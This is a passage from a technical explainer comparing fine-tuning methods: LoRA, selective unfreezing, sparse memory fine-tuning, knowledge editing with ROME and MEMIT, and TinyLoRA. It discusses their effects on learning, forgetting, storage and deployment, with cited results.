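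Capacity can explain LoRA's poor results on documents. A rank-256 adapter on this model has roughly 640 million weights, which can hold 1.3 to 2.2 billion bits at 2 to 3.4 bits each. At one bit per token, 20 billion tokens could contain about ten times as much. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA falls behind on datasets this large. The question sets fit easily, and the rank-256 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning on them.

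The scores at lower ranks are harder to explain. After four passes through the code questions, rank 64 scored 0.417 and rank 16 scored 0.358, well below full fine-tuning's 0.497. Yet a rank-64 adapter should hold at least 320 million bits, over four times what 73 million tokens would need. This mismatch may come from the choice of measure. Thinking Machines Lab compared the average loss per token, but one wrong token can make a whole program fail its tests, so a small difference in loss could produce a large difference in the programming score.

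The largest recent comparison is from O'Neill and colleagues in September 2026, who trained nine models on data from four business customers, using LoRA at rank 64 on all layers. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, which is too consistent to be chance. But LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 per token on the smallest model to 0.003 on the largest. These results support using LoRA for small datasets, though they show a slight disadvantage where Thinking Machines Lab reported none. O'Neill and colleagues did not test the large datasets on which LoRA did badly in 2024.

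In the table, LoRA forgets much less than full fine-tuning for code, but only slightly less for mathematics. Some of this advantage comes from learning less, since the rank-64 adapter kept its old abilities well but was worse at programming. But Biderman and colleagues found that on the code questions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

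### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of forgetting inside the matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a set of directions and shows how strongly the matrix acts along each one. They compared the ten strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions in the original. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the ten had a close match. After LoRA, some were unlike any direction in the original matrix, and the researchers called these intruder dimensions. Intruder dimensions became rarer at very high ranks.

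To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened only the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy in mathematics by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the intruders do cause some of the forgetting. The Llama 2 models came from Biderman and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence that LoRA forgets less.

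The researchers also trained RoBERTa, a small, older model that classifies text. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at the same accuracy. But at high learning rates it produced many intruder dimensions and forgot more, which could not be detected from its accuracy on the new task. Setting α to 8 instead of twice the rank also increased forgetting.

This is a problem for the usual advice on learning rates. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest rate at which training stays stable. Thinking Machines Lab and O'Neill and colleagues both chose their rates by the loss on the new task, and Thinking Machines Lab reports no test of forgetting. A developer who cares about the model's older abilities should test them at several learning rates and accept a slightly higher loss on the new task if that preserves them.

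Other results also vary with the data. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning on one dataset (a forgetting score of 6.62 against 5.30) and much less on another (0.43 against 2.69). *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA. A penalty on changes that matter to older abilities recovered about 4 percentage points.

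Merging one adapter after another seems particularly risky. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and by the end LoRA had forgotten more than full fine-tuning at every rank they tried. They recommend keeping adapters separate.

### Separate adapters after release

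If an adapter stays separate from the model's original weights, any forgetting it causes affects only the requests that use it. A company can send legal questions to the model with a legal adapter and everything else to the original model, which keeps all its old abilities.

Keeping A and B separate from the base model also makes it practical to store many versions. Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 adapters, which covered two attention matrices per layer at rank 4, took up 35 megabytes each. A hundred versions with one shared base would need 354 gigabytes, while a hundred complete copies would need 35 terabytes. A server can also handle requests for different versions at the same time. It multiplies all the inputs by the shared matrix W together, then adds the result of each request's own A and B. The research system Punica and the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang work this way. Merged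 versions can't share the multiplication because each has a different W′.

A company can withdraw an update quickly by no longer loading the adapter, so that the next request runs on the original weights. If it has merged the adapter, it can subtract (α/r)BA from each adapted matrix, but rounding can leave small errors, so it should keep the original file as well. Removing an adapter to undo one mistake also removes any corrections the adapter contains.

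Training an adapter doesn't change the base file, so the developer's earlier tests of the base remain valid. But the base with an adapter is a different model, which may have lost abilities or stopped refusing dangerous requests, so the company has to test each combination it offers. It also has to train new adapters when it changes the base, because A and B are useful only with the weights they were trained alongside.

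An adapter file can also reveal its training data. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes among the training examples for a small Qwen model, and after SFT the adapter had stored 92% of the information in them. After RL it had stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly and so received almost no reward. A company that uses SFT on customer records should therefore guard the adapter as carefully as the records.

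## Choosing which existing weights to unfreeze

Selective unfreezing means training some of a model's existing weights and keeping the rest frozen. Because it adds no new weights, the updated model has the same size and speed as the original. The developer can store the update as a list of the weights that changed.

Choosing which weights to unfreeze is difficult. In the spam filter's second round of training, freezing *a* would have saved the old rule, but freezing *b* would have pushed *a* to 0 and destroyed the rule completely, a worse result than training both weights. For a language model, each method has to select weights by some indirect sign, such as a weight's position, its gradient or how often the model uses it.

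### Gradual unfreezing

In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) turned a small language model into a text classifier. They first trained only the last layer, because they expected it to hold the least general knowledge. After each pass through the data, they unfroze the next layer down, until every layer was training.

Gradual unfreezing by itself lowered the error rate on film reviews only from 6.87% with full fine-tuning to 6.37%, and made no difference on two other datasets. The larger gains came from combining it with lower learning rates for lower layers and a schedule that raises the learning rate briefly and then reduces it slowly. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) later reported slightly worse results with gradual unfreezing on all tasks, though training was somewhat faster.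 Every weight is free to change by the end, so the technique controls when weights are trained more than which ones.

### Matching the layers to the change in the data

Developers often train only the last few layers because they assume the early ones are general enough to keep. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed that training earlier layers can work better. They trained image classifiers one block of layers at a time on small datasets that differed from the original data in a known way.

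When the new images were blurred or noisy, training only the first block worked best, with 82.8% accuracy against 79.9% for full fine-tuning. A middle block was best when the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables. When only the labels changed, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on, training only the last layer reached 93.8%, against 85.9% for full fine-tuning. A classifier processes pixels in its early layers and assigns labels in its last, so a change in the pixels is best corrected near the input. With few examples, training the other blocks too can damage features that were already right. The advantage of training one block shrinks as the new dataset grows.

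Compared with training the whole network, training the wrong block can lower accuracy far more than training the right one raises it. Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the classifier's first block and then tried to repair the damage. Training only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training the whole network and 33.7% for training only the last layer.

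In another test, a classifier updated itself on a stream of unlabelled, corrupted images and kept every update. Its accuracy without updates was 46.5%. Updating only the first block raised this to 49.0%, but updating all the weights reduced it to 1.8% because each bad update made the next one worse.

Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper rule that compares the size of each group's gradient with the size of its weights:

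relative gradient norm = ‖gradient‖ / ‖weights‖

Groups with a higher ratio get a higher learning rate. This method needs only one run, and it matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets. But on the swapped labels it reached 87.7%, well below the 93.8% from the best single layer. All these scores are for the new kind of image, and Lee and colleagues did not report how well the classifiers still handled the original kind, so their results show more about learning from little data than about avoiding forgetting.

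### Random layers

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *LISA* to train a language model's own weights with as little memory as LoRA needs. They noticed that in LoRA training, the largest weights by far were in either the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, or the output layer, which produces the probabilities. LISA therefore always trains these two layers. It also unfreezes a few of the layers in between at random, trains them for a fixed number of steps, freezes them and picks again.

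Training two middle layers at a time, LISA needed 23 gigabytes of memory for Llama 2 7B, the same as LoRA at rank 128, while full fine-tuning needed 59. After training on 52,000 conversations, the model scored 4.94 with LISA on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 4.75 with full fine-tuning and 4.45 with LoRA. On school mathematics, however, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 67.1% with full fine-tuning, against 61.1% with LISA and 59.4% with LoRA.

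LISA saves memory at each step but leaves little of the model fixed over a whole run. Llama 2 7B has 32 middle layers, so after 50 random selections of two layers, each has a 96% chance of having been trained at least once.

### Layer choice in recent language models

Newer work on language models fits Lee and colleagues' findings fairly well. *LinguaMap* (2026) trains models to answer in the language the user wants, a change close to the output. Training the last layer worked best for Bloom-7.1B, and training the last two worked best for Qwen-3-32B. For translation, where the model has to handle unfamiliar input and output, *LLaMAX2* (2025) got its best results from training the bottom four layers together with the top fifteen. Training the layer just below those fifteen made translation worse. Both papers found their layers by trying many combinations, so a developer with a different model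 would probably have to search again.

Other methods use measurements to select layers, then add LoRA adapters only to those layers instead of unfreezing existing weights. *Aletheia* (2026) adds adapters to the half of the layers with the largest gradients, which made training 15% to 28% faster.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, also tested whether the choice reduces forgetting. They use the average squared gradient of a layer's weights to measure how sensitive the new task is to that layer. Computing gradients is expensive, so they substitute a cheaper measure, the cosine similarity between what enters a layer and what leaves it:

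similarity = (input · output) / (‖input‖ ‖output‖)

A similarity near 1 means the layer barely changes the direction of its input. Layers with low similarity tended to have large gradients, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. The method runs 100 example inputs through the model and adapts only layers with a similarity below 0.85. Running the inputs took 2.8 seconds on a 3-billion-weight Llama.

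After training on mathematics, four models with adapters only in the layers chosen by measurement scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher on mathematics than with adapters in every layer, and 6.0 to 14.3 points higher on common-sense questions. Pang and colleagues also tried adapting the same number of layers chosen at random. On the smallest model, the common-sense score was 25.8% with adapters in every layer, 27.1% with random layers and 31.8% with measured layers, so most of the gain on that model came from which layers they adapted rather than from adapting fewer.

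The common-sense tests probably also measure whether a model gives its answer in the expected form. Before any fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight Llama scored 32.0%, while the 3-billion-weight one scored 59.1%. Training the larger model on programming with ordinary LoRA raised its score to 61.7%, though programming data can hardly have taught it that much about everyday life. The chosen layers may partly preserve the habit of answering in the expected form.

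### Bias terms

Most layers in older language models multiply their input by a matrix and add a list of numbers called biases. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) froze all the matrices and trained only the biases and a small new classification layer. The biases make up 0.08% of the weights in BERT-large, an older model that classifies text. On nine measures of language understanding, BitFit averaged 84.2 on the validation data, compared with 84.1 for full fine-tuning.

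They then trained an equally small random selection of weights on the smaller BERT-base. The random weights averaged 78.5 and the biases 82.4, so the biases are unusually useful for their number. Changing a bias can shift a layer's output for every input, which may be enough to bring out abilities the model already has.

On question answering, BitFit beat full fine-tuning with small training sets but lost to it with large ones. It also has limited use today because some newer models, including the Llama family, have no biases in their linear layers.

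### Fisher masks

A more general approach scores every weight separately and unfreezes those with the highest scores. The usual score is the empirical Fisher information, which for weight j is:

F(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ∂ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / ∂θ(j) ]²

To score a weight, the developer takes the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer yᵢ for each of N inputs xᵢ, squares each gradient, and averages the squares. Pang and colleagues' layer measure averages this score over all the weights in a layer.

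The score is useful because it predicts how much a small change in a weight will alter the model's outputs. If each weight j moves by a small amount δ(j), and interactions between weights are ignored, then:

KL(old ‖ new) ≈ ½ Σⱼ F(j) · δ(j)²

Changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the divergence if its score is 4, but only 0.0002 if its score is 0.04. Strictly, the formula holds for the exact Fisher information, which averages over answers sampled from the model. The empirical version uses the answers in the dataset because they are already available.

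Yi-Lin Sung, Varun Nair and Colin Raffel proposed the Fisher mask in 2021. The developer computes Fisher scores on examples of the new task, unfreezes the small fraction of weights with the highest scores, and keeps that selection throughout training. Computing the mask requires one set of backward passes before training starts. The method saves less computation than freezing whole layers, because ordinary software still computes the full gradient for each matrix before discarding most of it.

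A weight with a high score on the new task is useful for learning that task, but may not be safe to change. In the spam filter, colleagues' messages that contain "free" give *a* and *b* the same gradient and therefore the same score. Strangers' messages also depend on *a*, but this appears only in the old data, so the scores give the owner no basis for freezing *a* rather than *b*. Elastic weight consolidation instead computes Fisher scores on old tasks and penalises changes to the weights that matter for them.

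### Sparse memory fine-tuning

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of information to find weights that the model uses heavily for the new material and rarely for anything else. This would be hard in an ordinary MLP layer, where every weight takes part in processing every token, so they use a model with a memory layer.

**The memory layer.** Lin and colleagues replaced the MLP in one middle layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of about a million slots before pretraining it. Each slot has a key and a value, both of which are lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query q, finds the 32 keys that match it best, and returns a weighted average of their values:

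y = Σᵢ sᵢ · vᵢ, where s = softmax(q · kᵢ)

The sum runs over the 32 chosen slots, and softmax turns their match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer does this four times per token with different queries, then scales the result according to the input. The rest of the table has no effect on that token.

**Choosing the slots.** Training every slot that a batch reads still causes a lot of forgetting, because some slots help with grammar and other general work. Lin and colleagues rank the slots by TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are typical of one document and rare in others:

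score(i) = (reads of slot i / all reads in the batch) × log [ (B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1) ]

B is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of general pretraining text, and Bᵢ is how many of them read slot i at least once. A slot that accounts for 5% of the reads in the new batch but is read in every background batch scores zero, because the logarithm is zero. Another slot accounts for only 1% of the reads but is read in just 10 background batches, so its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/11), or about 0.045. The method would train the second slot and leave the first unchanged.

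**The masked gradient.** Only the t highest-scoring slots may change:

new vᵢ = old vᵢ − learning rate × mᵢ × gradient

The mask mᵢ is 1 for a selected slot and 0 for any other. It only determines which slots training updates, so all the slots that the batch reads still contribute to the output. The selection is new for every batch, and the keys and the rest of the model stay frozen.

The main experiment set t to 500 and taught the model 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one at a time. Each batch contained different paraphrases of a single fact. The researchers then measured how well the model could still answer general questions from another dataset, NaturalQuestions. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer.

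| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions F1 |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

Sparse memory fine-tuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, with t set to 10,000. All three methods reached the same score on the new material, and sparse memory fine-tuning again forgot less.

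Further tests support the explanation that the choice of slots matters. Selecting slots only by how often the model reads them on the new batch caused more forgetting at the same t, and the difference was larger at smaller t. Using the TriviaQA questions themselves as the background also increased forgetting, because the score then no longer protected slots that general text depends on. A fact's paraphrases and its question typically have 100 to 500 slots in common, and training 25 slots was enough for a correct answer on two of the three facts examined in detail.

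Lin and colleagues trained the baselines and the memory with different optimizers, which affects the size of the gap in forgetting. The baselines used AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and shrinks weights slightly at every step, so it can alter a slot whose current gradient is zero. The memory used SGD, which makes plain gradient steps. Sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less when every method used AdamW. When LoRA used SGD, its best run reached an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts, and its NaturalQuestions score fell from about 0.14 to 0.09. That loss of roughly 36% is about half the headline figure, though LoRA also learned less than the memory model, which scored above 0.7. Full fine-tuning with SGD reached 0.65 and lost almost all of its NaturalQuestions score.

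The model was also weak, with a starting score of 0.14. The evidence comes from this one small model answering factual questions, and a database could supply such facts without any training. Lin and colleagues hope to use the method for skills such as programming but have not tested it on them. It is unclear how many facts the table can hold. If every fact changed a different 500 slots, 1,000 facts would use half of the table's million slots.

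### Adding memory to an ordinary model

Most released models have no memory layer, so a developer would have to add one. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three MLP layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with memory layers, then trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement. They report that the model learned quickly and forgot little, but the evidence is weak. They did not compare the method with LoRA, they present the results only as graphs, and they give two different accounts of which task the model was learning.

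A month later, the same four researchers did a more careful study, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They compared two options, replacing the MLP layers or keeping them and adding memory beside them. They trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions, then tested for forgetting with quiz questions and with perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

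| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity | Quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory in place of MLPs | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory beside MLPs | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Both memory results in the table use a different slot score, which compares a slot's share of reads in the new batch, p(i), with its share in background text, b(i):

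score(i) = p(i) · log [ p(i) / b(i) ]

With slots selected by TF-IDF score, memory beside the MLPs kept the old abilities equally well but gained only 0.2 points on the medical questions. Selecting slots in a way that protects the old abilities can therefore also exclude slots that the new task needs.

Adding memory beside the MLPs clearly caused less forgetting than LoRA, but the model learned only about half as much. A LoRA run stopped at the same 2.5-point gain might also have caused less forgetting, but Gupta and colleagues did not test one. The gain is small for a test of 1,000 questions, where sampling error alone is about 1.5 points. The added memory also makes the model about 10% larger, and it needs a separate round of training before the developer can teach it anything.

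### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing is meant to locate one fact in the weights and change it directly. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022.

Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a model. The model first completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Researchers then add noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model no longer gives the right answer. They restore the original internal values one place at a time and record which ones bring "Seattle" back. Restoring the values of the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect.

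ROME treats one matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k stands for the subject, and Wk is what the layer retrieves about it. To change the answer to "Paris", ROME searches for an output v that makes the model say "Paris", then changes W so that it returns v for k:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the inputs that W receives from ordinary text, and including it keeps the average change in the outputs for those inputs as small as possible. The change to W has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter, but ROME calculates it in one step.

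Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing, which is used to locate where a model retrieves a fact, is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. An edit can work in a layer other than the one where the model retrieves the fact.

Repeated edits interfere with each other. Suppose that C has no effect, every k has length 1, and the inputs for two facts overlap by 0.6. The second edit then adds 60% of its correction to the output for the first fact. Real overlaps are usually much smaller, but in a series of 1,000 edits, the last 999 all disturb the output for the first fact. They also disturb the output for everything else that passes through the matrix.

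MEMIT, a successor from the same group, reduces the problem by calculating many edits together and spreading them over several layers. Its developers used it to insert up to 10,000 facts into the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. A deployed model, however, would need corrections as errors come to light. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues tested edits made one after another and found that, with both ROME and MEMIT, the model gradually forgot earlier edits and lost general abilities, then suddenly collapsed. A later study by Gupta's group traced the sudden collapses under ROME to a flaw in its code, but fixing the flaw did not prevent the gradual decline.

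AlphaEdit (2024) restricts each change to directions that ordinary inputs barely use, and models still worked after 2,000 of its edits. But the very low scores of the editing methods in Zheng and colleagues' test suggest that an edit may survive without giving the model useful knowledge.

### Requirements, costs and signs of failure

A useful check on any selection rule is to train an equal number of randomly chosen weights instead. If the model learns as much and forgets no more than it does with the selected weights, the rule provides no benefit.

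| Method | Needed in advance | Cost | How a wrong selection shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual unfreezing | An order for the layers | Extra passes through the data | Forgetting similar to full fine-tuning |
| Surgical fine-tuning | The kind of change in the data, or labelled examples to test each block | One run per block, or one run with the gradient rule | Accuracy on the new data stays far below full fine-tuning |
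| LISA | How many layers to train at once and how often to switch | About 40% of the memory of full fine-tuning on a 7B model | The new skill falls short, as in mathematics on the 70B model |
| Adapters in sensitive layers | About 100 example inputs | Seconds of measurement, then faster training | No better than adapters in random layers |
| BitFit | A model with bias terms | Training under 0.1% of the weights | A growing gap behind full fine-tuning as data increase |
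| Fisher mask | New examples with correct answers | Backward passes before training | The new task improves while old abilities decline |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A memory layer and text that represents the old abilities | Special pretraining, or a retrofit that enlarges the model | Little learning if the slots are too rare, forgetting if they are too general |
| ROME and MEMIT | The exact fact, its new answer and statistics from ordinary text | A short calculation per fact | Rephrased questions fail, and earlier edits and general abilities decay |

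## How few parameters are enough to change behaviour

A rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable parameters. Researchers have since improved a model's math scores by training only 13 parameters. Older work on how many independent adjustments a task requires helps explain why so few can be enough.

### Intrinsic dimension

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, and the loss is zero whenever the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Training has to satisfy only ten conditions, so ten well-placed adjustments are enough, and the weights can vary in 990 other ways without affecting the loss. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce intrinsic dimension, which is ten here.

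Nobody can count the conditions in a real network, so Li and colleagues estimated the number by experiment. They froze the D starting weights, θ₀, and trained only a short list of d numbers, z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

P is a frozen random matrix with D rows and d columns. Each number in z moves all the weights together along one random direction. Because z starts at zero, training begins from the original network. The researchers raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They set the threshold below 100% because at 100% the required d varied widely with tiny differences in accuracy.

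| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| Playing the video game Pong | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Classifying small photographs | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Memorising random labels for digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |

Network size had little effect on intrinsic dimension. Across 20 networks for recognising digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Fitting random labels required far more trained numbers, about 3.8 per label, because the labels follow no pattern and the network had to store each one.

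These networks started from random weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) started from pretrained language models instead. RoBERTa-Large, an older model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 numbers to learn whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 to learn whether two questions do. BERT-Base, a smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two tasks.

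Pretraining seems to be why so few parameters are enough. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling as pretraining continued, and it also tended to be lower in larger models. A well-pretrained model already has most of what a task needs, so fine-tuning has less to add.

The threshold of 90% of full fine-tuning's score is fairly easy to reach on these tasks. If full fine-tuning gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, the small version passes with 81%, while guessing gets about half. But random directions are an inefficient way to search, so better-chosen directions could need even fewer parameters.

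### How TinyLoRA works

LoRA can't shrink to a few hundred weights, because even at rank 1 it trains a full row and a full column for every matrix it adapts. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, remove this limit with a method called TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

1. The method breaks W into directions by singular value decomposition and keeps the two strongest. U and V contain these directions, and Σ contains their strengths. All three stay frozen.
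2. A two-by-two matrix between Σ and Vᵀ controls how the change mixes and scales the two directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of this small matrix directly.
3. TinyLoRA instead builds the small matrix as a weighted sum of frozen random matrices, P₁ to Pᵤ. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ.
4. Several of the model's weight matrices can share the same v. If all of them do, the whole model has only u trained numbers, and u can be 1.

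For example, suppose u = 1, v₁ = 0.5, and P₁ has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). The small matrix then has the rows (0.5, −1) and (0, 0.5). Raising v₁ to 1 doubles the change in every weight matrix that shares it. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model has 196 matrices to adapt, so with u = 1 and 13 trained numbers, about 15 matrices share each number.

Morris and colleagues trained this model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems. In the RL runs, the model made three passes through the data, attempting each problem four times per pass, and earned a reward only when its final answer exactly matched the correct one.

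| Trained numbers | Score after RL | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single parameter with RL raised the score by about 4 points, while SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters. But the SFT runs used solutions provided to the model, and Morris and colleagues note that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

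### Problems with the headline result

In a second table in the same paper, the model's GSM8K score before training is 88.2%, not 76%. Training 13 parameters raises it to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15.

Differences in prompts or scoring are the most likely explanation for the gap between the untrained scores. The same table gives 76.0% for the untrained 3-billion-weight Qwen model, which could suggest that someone read the wrong row, but that model also scored lower in the GSM8K experiments. In one of them it reached 70% after improving by more than 10 points, so it started below 60%. Both models therefore scored at least 12 points lower in the GSM8K experiments than in the table. The table takes its untrained scores from another group's paper, and its training runs used harder problems and a different prompt format. If prompts or scoring do explain the gap, part of the 15-point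 gain may have come from learning to give answers in the form that the scoring program accepts.

The table's averages over six mathematics tests, five of them harder than GSM8K, are better evidence that tiny updates work:

| Qwen2.5 model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
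| 7B-Math | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7B-Instruct model about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training 196 parameters gave it 87% of that improvement, but gave the 7B-Math model, which is the same size, only 29%. The number of parameters needed therefore varies between models, even models of the same size.

Llama models barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters, but reached 85% with 500. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines Lab used a Llama model for its main RL experiments because Qwen's developers report pretraining on data that improves mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds.

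Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to the performance of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues predict that models with trillions of weights will need only a handful for many tasks, but they tested much smaller models, and only on mathematics.

### Bits per attempt

RL can work with small adapters because each scored attempt supplies so little information. One bit is the upper limit when the reward records only right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average amount is:

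H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of a pass/fail attempt carries 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time. The model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

In one RL experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. At the 2.4 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues measured for rank 1, it could hold about 7 million bits, over 20 times that amount. SFT needs more capacity because every token of the answers it trains on can carry information. An RL attempt may contain thousands of tokens, so the lab estimates that RL absorbs roughly a thousandth as much information per token.

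Morris and colleagues add that RL makes it easier to separate useful information from noise. The wording of the model's attempts varies at random, and the influence of any variation that doesn't affect the reward averages out over many attempts. SFT has no reward to indicate which parts of an answer matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the method.

In the TinyLoRA run, the upper limit was very loose. The 90,000 attempts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but 13 numbers of 16 bits each can store only 208 bits, so whatever the model gained from those attempts fits in 26 bytes.

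The 13 trained numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little space to hold instructions for school mathematics. The model's billions of frozen weights already let it read, do arithmetic and work step by step, and the 13 numbers make it use these abilities more reliably. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly have learned to write longer solutions, which is known to help with mathematics.

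The information argument therefore concerns how much an adapter must store, and it puts no limit on how much behaviour can change. A single bit can choose between two long programs that are already on a computer. The argument also doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will find the right setting, even when the adapter has room for it. For material the model has never seen, such as a list of new customer names, the adapter has to store the content itself, as Li and colleagues' network did with random labels.

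### How many weights RL changes

RL seems to change relatively few weights even when every weight is free to change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared publicly released models before and after RL. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, RL changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT usually changed 85% or more. The weights that RL changed were spread fairly evenly over nearly all the matrices.

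The researchers then repeated two of the training runs from the same starting models, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher than those from the first runs, with 72.2% against 69.8% on mathematics in one case. Over 90% of their weights matched the weights from the first runs to within 0.00001. This doesn't make training cheaper, because developers need the full run to find out which weights to freeze.

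Mukherjee and colleagues think weights stay unchanged mainly because the training text is close to what the model already produces, and so calls for little change. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left 81.4% unchanged when the model had first been through SFT on similar data, but under 8% when it had not. A KL penalty made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged when it was used and 68.8% when it was not.

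### Changes too small to store

Later papers attribute much of this pattern to rounding. Developers usually run language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears.

For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is 0.02/256, or about 0.000078. The nearest values that bf16 can represent are roughly 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014, and anything in between is rounded to one of them. A typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003, and the Adam optimizer moves a weight by about that much per step, so the stored weight would change only after around 26 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 has a threshold of only 0.000002, so one step could change it.

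Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, tested this explanation on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bf16 value. Training software normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where the small changes add up, so many more bf16 values change over a whole run than in a single step.

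During RL, one group of machines often trains the model while another generates its attempts, and the second group must regularly receive the new weights. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the bf16 values that have changed. For a 7-billion-weight model, this cuts each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes and still produces an exact copy.

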